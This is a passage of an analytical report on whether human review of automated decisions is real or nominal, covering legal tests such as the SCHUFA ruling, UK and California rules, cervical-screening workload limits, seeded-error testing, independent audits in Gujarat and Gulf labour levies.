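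In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered whether a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score. A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant with a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A credit agency therefore cannot argue that a loan officer makes the decision if she nearly always follows its score.

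In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions in February 2026. Under these provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define the phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

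The answer matters less in Britain than in the EU. As Rijo explains, British firms may now automate most of their significant decisions if they provide safeguards, although tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. A British firm can still use a nominal reviewer to avoid the safeguards, but it no longer needs one to get around a prohibition.

California has the most explicit test. Its privacy regulator finalised rules in July 2025 on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027. A business falls outside the rules if its reviewer meets three conditions:

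- she knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- she analyses the output together with any other relevant information;
- she has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the regulator dropped that provision after businesses objected. The final rules therefore don't cover a tool that strongly influences a qualified reviewer.

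| Test | Authority | Information | Competence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines | Must be able to change the decision | Must consider all relevant data | Required | Firm should record the stage at which the person acts |
| Amsterdam appeal court | Must have a real influence | No separate test | Firm must show qualifications and knowledge | No separate test |
| SCHUFA ruling | No separate test | Depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score | No separate test | Can apply as soon as the agency produces the score |
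| UK Act | Part of "meaningful", undefined | Extent of profiling must be considered | Part of "meaningful", undefined | While the decision is being taken |
| California's rules | Must be able to make or change the decision | Must analyse the output and other relevant information | Must know how to interpret and use the output | No separate test |

None of them sets a minimum time per case, and neither does the EU AI Act.

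### A loan officer with 400 scores a day

A bank's software scores loan applications and recommends approving or refusing each one, and a loan officer confirms or changes the result. In an eight-hour day she handles 400 applications, an average of 72 seconds each, and changes two results, an override rate of 0.5 percent. That rate alone is little evidence of whether her review is real or nominal.

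Very different working days would produce the same figures. The officer might click through all 400 applications at a steady pace, looking only at the score. Or she might spend 15 seconds on each of 380 clear-cut applications, which would take 95 minutes. She would then have more than six hours for the 20 borderline ones, or about 19 minutes each. Most people would call her review nominal in the first case, but in the second she seems to use her time sensibly.

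Under the European guidelines, the answer can differ from case to case, because Article 22 protects each applicant separately. All 400 of the first officer's decisions are probably solely automated. The second officer really decided the 20 borderline cases, but perhaps not the other 380, if 15 seconds gave her time only to read the score and confirm it. In that case, an applicant she refused in 15 seconds could demand human intervention, but one she refused after 19 minutes could not. A court would need to know what the officer looked at in the particular applicant's case, and her daily average would help little.

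The SCHUFA test depends more on the overall pattern of decisions. If the bank buys its scores from an agency and follows them 398 times out of 400, it appears to draw strongly on them. The refusal rate among people with poor scores is more relevant. If 100 of the day's applicants had poor scores and the officer approved two of them, a poor score still led to refusal 98 percent of the time. But a careful officer who examined every file and agreed with an accurate score would produce the same percentage. The court has not settled how to distinguish reliance on a score from independent agreement with it.

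Under the British test, the bank would struggle to show that the first officer's review is meaningful. A credit score is a form of profiling, and she adds almost nothing to it. The second officer's work on the borderline applications is probably meaningful, but the Act doesn't make clear whether quickly confirming an obvious result is enough.

California's rules would exempt many bank loans, because the state's privacy law does not cover data subject to the federal law on financial privacy. Their test still shows how a firm could meet some of the conditions on paper. If the first officer has taken a course on the scoring system and her job description lets her change results, she meets the conditions on competence and authority. She fails only because she does not analyse any other information, and somebody would have to show that.

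### Who could prove it

Nearly all the evidence belongs to the bank.

| What a court needs to know | Useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Could she change the result? | Targets, and how often managers reversed her changes | The bank and the officer |
| What information did she use? | A log of the documents she opened | The bank |
| Did she understand the score? | Training records, and her explanations of past decisions | The bank and the officer |
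| Did she review this application? | Time on the file, and any notes she made | The bank and the officer |

The applicant usually knows only that the bank refused her, but the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A firm that considers these a trade secret must submit them to a court or regulator, which decides what to disclose. An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

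The applicant may learn from an explanation of the score why the software rated her poorly, but not what the officer did with the rating. She might learn a little more from the bank's access logs. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the Court of Justice held that a customer may find out when staff consulted his data and why, though generally not which employees did so. The applicant has a strong case if the log shows that nobody opened her file before the refusal, but if somebody opened it for 15 seconds, she still has to argue that the review wasn't meaningful.

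The officer is the best witness because she knows whether she reads the files and what happens when she disagrees, but she could lose her job for speaking up.

It therefore matters a great deal who loses when evidence is missing. The GDPR makes firms responsible for showing that they comply, and in Amsterdam the gaps in Uber's evidence counted against the company. In the American lawsuit against Cigna, the lack of evidence counted against the three patients who dropped out. California's new rules do not let applicants sue over such violations and leave enforcement to the privacy regulator and the attorney general.

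A regulator can demand records that an applicant would never see, but its investigation can take years. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for violating Article 22 and the duty to inform drivers about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation.

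The fine is the second-largest under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. It is more than four times the $177 million needed to deter nominal review in the earlier example, so at least one regulator is willing to impose penalties that large. But Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that Uber has appealed and that its software had deactivated accounts with no human review, so the authority did not have to judge the quality of any review. Other companies could respond to the fine by hiring real reviewers, or by hiring nominal ones, which would make the next investigation harder.

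### Article 22 in late 2026

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's member states, who negotiate through the Council, seemed to agree. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to have removed the Commission's proposed changes to the article's structure.

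The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. But its explanatory text would widen the exception for contracts by allowing automation to count as "necessary" even if a person could have made the same decision. If several automated methods worked equally well, the firm would have to use the least intrusive one.

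The bank in the example has officers who can assess loans, so an applicant can now argue that automation is convenient rather than necessary. Under the June wording, the bank could rely on the contract exception, let the software decide all 400 applications, and have a person reconsider the disputed ones. It would have less reason to employ a nominal reviewer, because full automation would be legal. The change could reduce paper compliance, but only by removing the requirement that firms were pretending to meet. Banks that now review applications properly might stop doing so.

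The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and its case law still apply.

### Detailed tests or vague ones?

A legislature that wants to exclude nominal reviewers could define a real one in more detail, as California has, but firms could answer each new condition with a new document. To show that its loan officer is competent, the bank can send her on a one-day course. At $60 an hour this costs $480, or roughly half a cent for each of the about 92,000 applications she handles in a working year. A job description that gives her authority costs even less. Saudi firms similarly met the demand for wage records and authenticated contracts without necessarily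 giving anyone work to do.

The main expense is the officer's time. Increasing the average review from 72 seconds to five minutes would raise its cost from $1.20 to $5. A legal minimum of five minutes would be much harder to meet cheaply, but it would also waste a lot of honest reviewers' time, since the 380 clear-cut applications alone would take almost 32 hours.

Defenders of detailed tests reply that nobody can enforce a word like "meaningful". An honest lender cannot tell how much review is enough, and a regulator may hesitate to bring an expensive case it could lose over a definition. Wilson and colleagues note that Britain's data protection regulator insists on meaningful human input, but that academic papers and suppliers' promotional material rarely make clear how to achieve it.

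The cases so far only partly support this reply. The Amsterdam court had no detailed definition of a real reviewer and still rejected Uber's. New York's rules are fairly precise about how much weight a score must carry for the law to apply, so employers can see how to stay outside it. An employer with two criteria, the score and the recruiter's opinion, can weight each at 50 percent so that the score does not outweigh the opinion. The burden of proof may explain the difference better than the wording of the rules does. Uber had to show a court what its staff contributed, while New York's employers mostly judged for themselves whether the law applied, and hardly anyone checked.

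Detailed rules about evidence therefore seem more useful than a detailed definition of a reviewer. A law could keep a broad term such as "meaningful" but require firms to record which documents the reviewer opened, what she changed and how often her managers reversed her. It could also presume that a decision was automated if the records are missing. A bank that carries out real reviews could collect most of this information automatically. Faking it would require inventing activity for thousands of decisions, which is riskier than printing a training certificate, though software could help with the faking.

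Even accurate records would not expose an officer who opens every bank statement and spends six minutes on each file but always follows the score.

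## Which designs have kept human checking real?

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer had trouble with nominal review decades before AI. A screener checks a smear, a slide of cells from the cervix, under a microscope for abnormal cells. Most slides are normal, and if she misses an abnormal one, years may pass before anyone finds out. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that in the 1980s some American laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The Wall Street Journal exposed these "Pap mills" in November 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* describes a woman who was told for four years that her tests were normal, until a fourth laboratory found abnormal cells that needed surgery.

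### Limits on workload

Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the following year. eCFR's *Title 42*, the government's online text of federal health regulations, contains the resulting rules. A person may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, however many laboratories she works for. She must spend at least eight hours on 100 slides, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each, and if she screens for only four hours, her limit is 50.

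Federal rules also require checks on screeners' results. A senior colleague must re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases a screener considers negative, including some from high-risk patients, before the laboratory reports them. If a patient is later found to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must review that patient's negative slides from the previous five years. A supervisor sets each screener's workload limit based on her accuracy and reconsiders it every six months. Screeners must also take proficiency tests.

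Kasneci and Kasneci propose something similar for AI, which they call minimum review budgets, but they have not tested it. A daily limit has an advantage over a minimum time per case because it lets the reviewer spend longer on harder cases. A loan officer limited to 100 applications a day could confirm 80 obvious ones in a minute each and have 20 minutes for each of the other 20.

A workload limit also makes nominal review more expensive. In the earlier example of a million automated decisions, a nominal review cost $0.17 and saved the firm $8.83. If each reviewer may handle only 100 cases in an eight-hour day, the firm pays $4.80 per case even if she only glances at each one, and faking the review saves only $4.20. With a limit of 48 cases a day, or ten minutes each, faking saves nothing, because the firm pays for the reviewer's time whether or not she uses it.

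This works only if the firm reports her hours honestly and does not give her other work once she has clicked through her cases. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed, had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff screening too fast. He found such cases himself with a calculator, and the laboratories were always surprised. He also estimated that 95 to 99 percent of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum, which suggests that many supervisors treat the individual assessment as a formality.

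According to Bredt, a laboratory whose screener exceeds the limit must have all her slides from that day screened again. This penalty suits the offence because the laboratory loses the time it saved and the patients get the review they should have had.

Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on the subject, told Paxton that workload limits had improved screening much more than proficiency tests had. She also said that the limit of 100 had no scientific basis. Her comparison is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and laboratories also adopted better ways of preparing slides in those years, which may explain some of the improvement.

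### How the limit treats AI

Software now does part of the screening. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a system that picks out 22 small areas of each slide for the screener to examine. If she sees nothing abnormal there, she can pass the slide without looking at the rest. The FDA set the limit for this system at 200 slides a day.

Federal rules require laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for slides screened with a machine's help. Hologic's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) gives the instructions for a newer product, in which AI selects images of suspicious cells and displays them in a gallery. Each AI-assisted review counts as half a slide, so a screener may complete 200 in eight hours, an average of 2.4 minutes each. If she also examines the whole slide under a microscope, the case counts as 1.5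 slides. A doubtful case therefore uses three times as much of her daily limit as one she passes straight away, which could discourage a closer look in a laboratory that wants to screen more slides.

The lower weight for AI-assisted slides halves the number of people a laboratory needs to screen them. Americans had about 65 million smear tests a year in the mid-2010s. Screening them all would take 2,600 people at 100 slides a day, or 1,300 at 200 a day, assuming 250 working days a year.

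The evidence on whether people can safely work at such speeds is mixed. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) followed three screeners in Indianapolis using the older imaging system. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, and then about 15 percent faster than that. Their average rose from 88 to 118 slides a day. Under the present counting method, 118 slides would count as about 83, well within the limit.

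The share of slides in which the screeners found something abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 percent (adding up their individual results gives 8.6 percent). Colleagues who rescreened every slide found 11 missed abnormalities from the first phase and 21 from the last, although that difference could be due to chance. The screeners said afterwards that they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. The study shows how people speed up when a manager asks them to, but it had only three screeners and used different slides in each phase, so it cannot establish exactly where accuracy starts to fall.

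Hologic's own trial is more favourable to the faster pace. Twelve screeners reviewed 1,994 cases between them, with median times ranging from 46 to 148 seconds. Slower screeners were no better at finding abnormal cases. Screening teams using the AI identified 81.5 percent of cases with high-grade abnormalities or cancer, compared with 74 percent without it, but they also raised more false alarms.

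The trial, however, compared fast people with slow people, while the Indianapolis study observed the same people as they sped up. Between 31 and 39 percent of the trial's cases were abnormal, several times the share in the Indianapolis laboratory. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well people stay attentive when abnormal slides are rare.

Elsheikh (2015) argues that the FDA's limits are too high because they rest on extrapolation. In the trial of the 2003 system, for example, one screener worked at screening for an average of 4.5 hours a day, and the researchers projected her speed over eight hours to get 230 slides, although nobody screened that many. The American Society of Cytopathology recommends that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per screener, by the present method of counting. If a fifth of the slides need a full examination, this allows 100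 actual slides a day, compared with about 143 under the federal limit. Some states are also stricter. New York's state laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), includes a limit of 80 gynecologic slides in proposed revisions to its standards.

Elsheikh also describes laboratories that set individual "expectations" instead of quotas, because the rules forbid using the maximum as a target. An insurer with a limit of 100 reviews a day could do the same, or argue that each case should count as half a review because its software does half the work.

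### Seeded errors

A workload limit gives reviewers time to check each case but doesn't ensure that they use it. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, can test whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airports do this with threat image projection. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then displays a message that the threat was not real.

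Suppose an inspector places 20 wrongful refusals among the cases of an insurance reviewer over a month. If she catches each one independently with probability q, the chance that she catches exactly k of them follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [20! / (k! × (20 − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(20 − k).

A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors will find 18 of 20 seeded errors on average, and one who catches 20 percent will find four. A pass mark of 12 will almost always separate them. The table shows how often the test would give the wrong result for different numbers of seeds.

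| Seeded errors | Pass mark | Chance that the 90 percent reviewer fails | Chance that the 20 percent reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 20 | 12 | 0.006% | 0.01% |

Twenty seeded errors reveal far more than the override rate does, but they are less useful for finer distinctions between reviewers. If the pass mark were 17, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would fail about 13 percent of the time, and one who catches 70 percent would pass about 11 percent of the time. Telling these two apart reliably would require more seeds. The calculation also assumes that the seeds are equally hard and the results are independent, but a tired reviewer may miss several in one afternoon.

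Seeding adds little work. A doctor who reviews 24 refusals a day handles 480 in a month of 20 working days, so 20 seeds add about 4 percent. They also make errors more common among the cases she reviews. If 1 percent of the real refusals are wrong, she would see about five errors a month without seeds and about 25 among 500 cases, or 5 percent, with them. Seeds with prompt feedback resemble the short bursts of frequent targets that helped Wolfe's participants, although a few seeds spread over a month may help less than a concentrated burst.

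A reviewer who overturned every refusal would catch all 20 seeds. The inspector therefore also needs to include refusals known to be correct and count how many of those the reviewer overturns. Someone also has to intercept the seeds the reviewer misses, so that no fictitious refusal goes further in the insurer's systems.

### Who should choose the seeds

An insurer that chose its own seeded errors could choose easy ones. Beck's participants caught 82 percent of simple mistakes but only 31 percent of the hardest kind. At those rates, an insurance reviewer would catch about 16 of 20 seeded errors with the wrong date or patient number, but about six of 20 in which the software had misunderstood a medical letter. An insurer that used only the first kind could truthfully report a detection rate of 80 percent.

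A company that runs its own test could also warn its staff, choose a quiet week, or repeat the test until the result is good. The seeds, or planted test cases, should therefore come from a regulator or another body that gains nothing from a high score. Real refusals that an outside doctor later overturned would make good seeds, with the names and dates changed. One example is the vitamin D claim that Cigna refused twice.

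Reviewers or their firm might still learn to recognise the planted cases. An invented patient may have no earlier claims, or the firm's software could flag cases that don't match its customer records. The regulator would also need the firm's technical staff to help insert convincing cases, so the firm could find out which ones they are.

In smear screening, an announced test is a weaker check than a hidden one. A testing programme run by the College of American Pathologists uses slides on which at least 90 percent of experts agree, because it would be unfair to fail someone over a doubtful case. Moriarty told Paxton that people had become much better at taking the test, but that it did not identify those who performed badly in their daily work. Placing known abnormal slides among routine ones measures a screener's everyday work, because she has no reason to try harder than usual. CAP Today's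 *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* reports that Renshaw and Elsheikh proposed this method, which they describe as uncommon in their field.

### Auditors whom the firm cannot choose

The strongest evidence for any of these designs comes from factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure its emissions.

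The system had many safeguards on paper. Every audit team needed qualified members and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), which was less than it cost to take the measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) concludes that auditors often skipped some measurements, so their review had, in effect, become nominal.

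Together with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
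- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were reported as just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system made such false reports 80 percent less likely. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement came from how auditors were chosen, paid and checked rather than from hiring more honest people.

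Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings.

The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped. The experiment also involved measurements that an engineer could repeat. Two competent doctors may disagree about whether a treatment is necessary, so a backcheck on an insurance reviewer would sometimes count a reasonable difference of opinion as an error.

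A large firm could recheck far less than 20 percent of its decisions. In the example of a million decisions with an error rate of 2 percent, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors made by the software. If the firm's reviewers caught 90 percent of errors, a thorough backcheck would find about two still uncorrected. If they caught only 20 percent, it would find about 16. At $10 per review, rechecking the sample would cost $10,000, compared with $10 million for the original reviews. Backchecks use real cases, so nobody can recognise them in advance as tests.

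Backchecks are much more expensive for assessing individuals. The firm would need 83 full-time reviewers, and 1,000 backchecks on each would cost $830,000. Giving each reviewer 20 seeded errors would cost about $17,000 in reviewing time. A regulator could sensibly use backchecks to judge the firm and seeded errors to find which reviewers need help.

Paying reviewers independently does not help if the pay favours one answer, as it does for Medicare's WISeR contractors. In Gujarat, auditors received the same fee whatever reading they reported. A firm could influence an independent reviewer by deciding which documents she sees, so she would need direct access to the original files. The engineers who did backchecks in Gujarat avoided this problem by taking their own samples at the plant. Gulf labour ministries that compare wage and contract records still depend on what employers and employees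 report.

### Protection for reviewers who disagree

A reviewer may find a mistake and still approve it because she fears her manager. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, directly addresses this problem. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and software may assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

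The directive requires platforms to employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee these systems and override their decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for overriding a decision. A person must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, the kind of decision the Dutch regulator fined Uber over. Workers can contest other significant decisions and ask for a person to review them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

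Four of the 27 EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging from the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report. About half of the other countries were still debating legislation.

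It is therefore too early to know whether the protection works. If a reviewer overrides too often, a platform could evade it fairly easily by giving her a poor performance rating for being slow or by not renewing her contract. She would then have to show that her overrides were the real reason, unless national law puts the burden of proof on the employer. The platform could also hire people who are unlikely to object.

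The protection costs little in wages, but it makes a reviewer who overrides correct decisions harder to remove. A platform could use seeded errors to show that a reviewer is careless, and a reviewer who had caught 18 of 20 seeded errors would have good evidence that her employer dismissed her for some other reason.

Legal protection also does not help with reviewers who never disagree. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed GMAC's foreclosure documents, does not seem to have signed them out of fear.

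### Judgement before recommendation

To counter automation bias, the software could require a reviewer to record her own judgement before it shows its recommendation. She may still change her mind, but the record will contain her first answer, the software's recommendation and the final decision.

Recording a reviewer's decision before she sees the software's score could expose the loan officer who spends six minutes on each file but always follows the score. Suppose she first records her own decision on 1,000 applications and disagrees with the software about 100 of them. If she then adopts the software's answer in 98 of those 100, she is relying on the score, however good or bad her first judgements were. If she disagrees about only five at first, her high rate of agreement looks genuine. A court applying the SCHUFA ruling could use such a record to tell reliance from independent agreement.

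The drawback is cost, because the reviewer has to do the whole assessment without help. If each judgement cost $10, reviewing a million cases this way would cost $10 million, but reviewing a random 5 percent would cost $500,000. A sample would also give reviewers regular practice at working unaided, which may help them keep their skills. But a reviewer who is asked for her own answer first knows that the case is in the sample, so she may take more care over it than over the other 95 percent.

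She could also type "refuse" every time and wait for the recommendation. An inspector would notice if her first answers were all the same or took three seconds each. More careful faking, such as using another AI system to produce the first answers, would be harder to detect.

In Hologic's system, the AI chooses which cells to show, in no particular order, and the screener classifies them herself. She saves time without seeing a suggested diagnosis, but she depends on the software to show her the right cells. In a small test on 30 abnormal slides, the software displayed at least one abnormal cell or cluster from every slide.

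Firms can also ask reviewers to give a reason for every decision. The UK Home Office asks for one only when they reject the system's recommendation, which makes agreeing less work. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers in high-stakes work justify decisions in their own words, based on evidence that the system displays. At $60 an hour, a reason that takes one minute to write adds $1 per decision, or $1 million a year in the example. Reviewers will probably start to paste in the same sentence or have AI write it, so someone needs to check a sample of the reasons against the files.

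### Matching the design to the failure

Review can still become a formality under any one of these measures. Gujarat's auditors had a limit on their workload but still reported false readings because the plants they audited could replace them. A reviewer who cannot be dismissed will still miss errors if she has only 72 seconds per case. A firm or regulator therefore needs to know why review is failing before choosing a remedy, and will often need more than one.

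| Cause of failure | Design that addresses it | Evidence | How a firm or reviewer could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many cases | Workload limit | Three screeners found fewer abnormalities when they sped up, but Hologic's trial found no link with speed | False hours, or counting AI-assisted cases as half |
| Errors too rare to hold attention | Seeded errors with feedback | Laboratory experiments on rare targets | Easy or recognisable seeds |
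| Seeing the machine's answer first | Judgement before recommendation | Experiments show the bias, but do not test this remedy | Token first answers |
| Too little information or knowledge | Difficult seeded errors to reveal the problem, then training and access to files | Beck's participants missed most errors that required knowledge of the rules | Testing only for simple mistakes |
| Cost of disagreeing | Protection from dismissal, and reasons for agreement as well as disagreement | None yet for the EU protection | Poor ratings, expired contracts or copied reasons |
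| Loss of skill | Regular unaided judgements on a sample of cases | Mixed evidence that skills decline, and none for this remedy | Using other software for the "unaided" cases |
| The firm gains from nominal review | Independent choice and payment of reviewers, with backchecks | Randomised experiment in Gujarat | Pay that rewards one answer, or control over the files |

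## Would prices or liability work better than a required human?

A firm that loses money on every real review has a reason to look for a way around the rule, however well a regulator tests its reviewers. The political economist Steffen Hertog makes a similar point about the Gulf quotas. As long as citizens cost much more than foreign workers, he argues, quotas will burden some firms far more than others, require constant monitoring and lead to phantom employment. He proposes that governments instead narrow the cost gap by charging firms for each foreign worker and subsidising citizens' wages. They should also let foreigners change employers freely, so that they can bargain for better pay. Each firm could then decide which jobs to give to citizens.

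### How large a fee would have to be

A fee on foreign workers narrows the gap twice if the government spends the money on citizens' wages. Let t be the monthly fee and k the share of private-sector workers who are citizens. There are (1 − k)/k foreigners for every citizen, so the fee pays for a subsidy of t(1 − k)/k per citizen. Together, the fee and the subsidy narrow the gap by

t + t(1 − k)/k = t/k.

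In Bahrain, foreigners hold about 81 percent of private-sector jobs, according to Alkhowaiter's *Bridging the Cost Gap* (2022), so k is about 0.19. In the late 2000s the government planned to charge firms BD75 a month for each foreign worker and BD600 for a two-year visa, or BD100 a month in total (about $265). By this formula, the plan could have narrowed the wage gap by BD526, more than the actual gap of BD200 to BD400. After businesses protested, the government settled for BD10 a month and BD200 for the visa, or about BD18 a month in total. That could have narrowed the gap by BD96 if all the money had gone into wage subsidies, but Bahrain spent 80 percent of it on training.

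The calculation favors the policy because it assumes that firms don't recover the fee by paying foreigners less, and that nobody collects the subsidy for a phantom job, as some Kuwaitis did. Hertog warns of both problems.

| Fee on foreign workers | Amount per month | Share of the wage gap covered by the fee alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, as planned | BD100 | 25–50% |
| Bahrain, as charged from 2008 | BD18 | 5–9% |
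| Saudi Arabia, from 2012 | SR200 | 7% or less where the gap was SR3,000 or more |
| Saudi Arabia, from 2020 | SR700–800 | About 20% |

### Bahrain and Oman

Bahraini citizens did better in the job market for a while. Their private-sector employment rose substantially between 2008 and 2009 after stagnating for two years, and their unemployment rate fell from about 7 percent in 2007 to 3.6 percent in 2010. Alkhowaiter found that the wage gap narrowed as soon as the fees went up. But these are national averages with no comparison group. Firms may have hired fewer low-skilled foreigners, which would raise the average foreign wage even if no worker's pay increased.

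A fee of BD18 also seems too small to have halved unemployment. Bahrain had also let foreign workers change employers without permission, but few did. In the first quarter of 2011, 4,271 of 453,661 foreign workers changed jobs, and only about 85 of those moved without their employer's consent.

After the 2011 unrest, the government suspended the BD10 fee to help local businesses. It brought back part of the fee in 2013, with a discount for small employers. It also required foreigners to stay with their first employer for a year and announced 20,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry. The wage gap widened again, but with so many changes at once, nobody can say how much suspending the fee contributed.

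Oman charged a levy of 7 percent on foreigners' wages to pay for training citizens, and from late 2006 it let foreigners switch employers. Between 2003 and 2010, the number of Omanis in private firms grew by 138 percent, compared with 22 percent for Saudis in Saudi Arabia. Hertog (2012), in *A comparative assessment of labor market nationalization policies in the GCC* (the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six states), considered Oman and Bahrain the most convincing cases for such incentives. But Oman also had quotas, and the levy did not stop firms from hiring foreigners, whose number more than doubled in the same years.

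### Saudi Arabia's larger levy

Saudi Arabia has tested a higher price. From late 2012 it charged firms SR200 a month (about $53) for each foreign worker beyond the number of Saudis they employed. It raised the levy to SR300 or SR400 in January 2018, depending on the firm's share of Saudis, and then in steps to SR700 or SR800 by 2020. Lopesciolo and colleagues attribute the increase to pressure on the government's budget. The IMF calculated that the full levy would equal about 20 percent of the average wage gap.

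The number of foreigners fell by 1.05 million, or about 10 percent, between the start of 2018 and September 2021, while the number of employed Saudis rose by 179,000, according to Saudi Gazette (2022). That is about one additional employed Saudi for every six foreigners who left. The period includes the pandemic, but Gulf Business' *Saudi reviews fees on foreign workers after exodus* reports that more than half a million had already left in the first half of 2018. Firms and workers also faced a new sales tax and higher fuel prices that year, so the levy was probably one of several causes.

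The wage gap narrowed too. *Closing the Wage Gap between Citizens and Foreign Labour* (Alkhowaiter, 2023) compared Saudi and foreign graduates in late 2017 and in the third quarter of 2022. The gap in their pay shrank by SR1,817 a month, or about a third, and the gap in their total cost to the employer shrank by 47 percent. But among men, the pay gap shrank because foreigners' wages rose by 19 percent while Saudis' wages stagnated. That increase suggests that firms did not simply take the levy out of foreign graduates' pay. It is weak evidence about labourers, who have less bargaining power.

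The levy's effects depend on who bears it. In a simulation published in 2018, the IMF found that if foreign workers bore it, employment of both Saudis and foreigners would stay about the same. If firms bore it, they would cut investment and wages. The economy would be smaller in either case.

Some Saudis also seem to have lost their jobs because of the levy. *KSA Women in the Labor Market* (2025), a policy note from Harvard's Growth Lab, found that employment among Saudi men fell slightly between 2018 and 2020, particularly among those on the minimum wage that counts toward the quota. As foreigners left, firms no longer needed these men to comply with Nitaqat. For example, a construction firm with 188 foreign workers and 12 Saudis just meets a 6 percent quota. If it loses a tenth of its foreign workers, it needs only 11 Saudis. Some of the men who lost their jobs may have been nominal hires,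 though the note does not establish this.

Saudi women's employment grew in the same years. The note credits this mainly to legal reforms, such as letting women drive and ending separate workplaces, along with a higher minimum wage and wage subsidies for new employees. It treats the quotas as a secondary cause. The subsidies' role gives some support to Hertog's approach, but about 40 percent of the growth was in jobs at or near the minimum wage, where nominal hires would also be likely.

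Hertog has since written that the levy narrowed the cost gap and boosted employment of nationals. The evidence is stronger for the narrower cost gap than for the rise in employment. Hertog is not a neutral judge, since he was the lead author of a World Bank report that recommended such fees to the Saudi labour ministry.

### From evasion to lobbying

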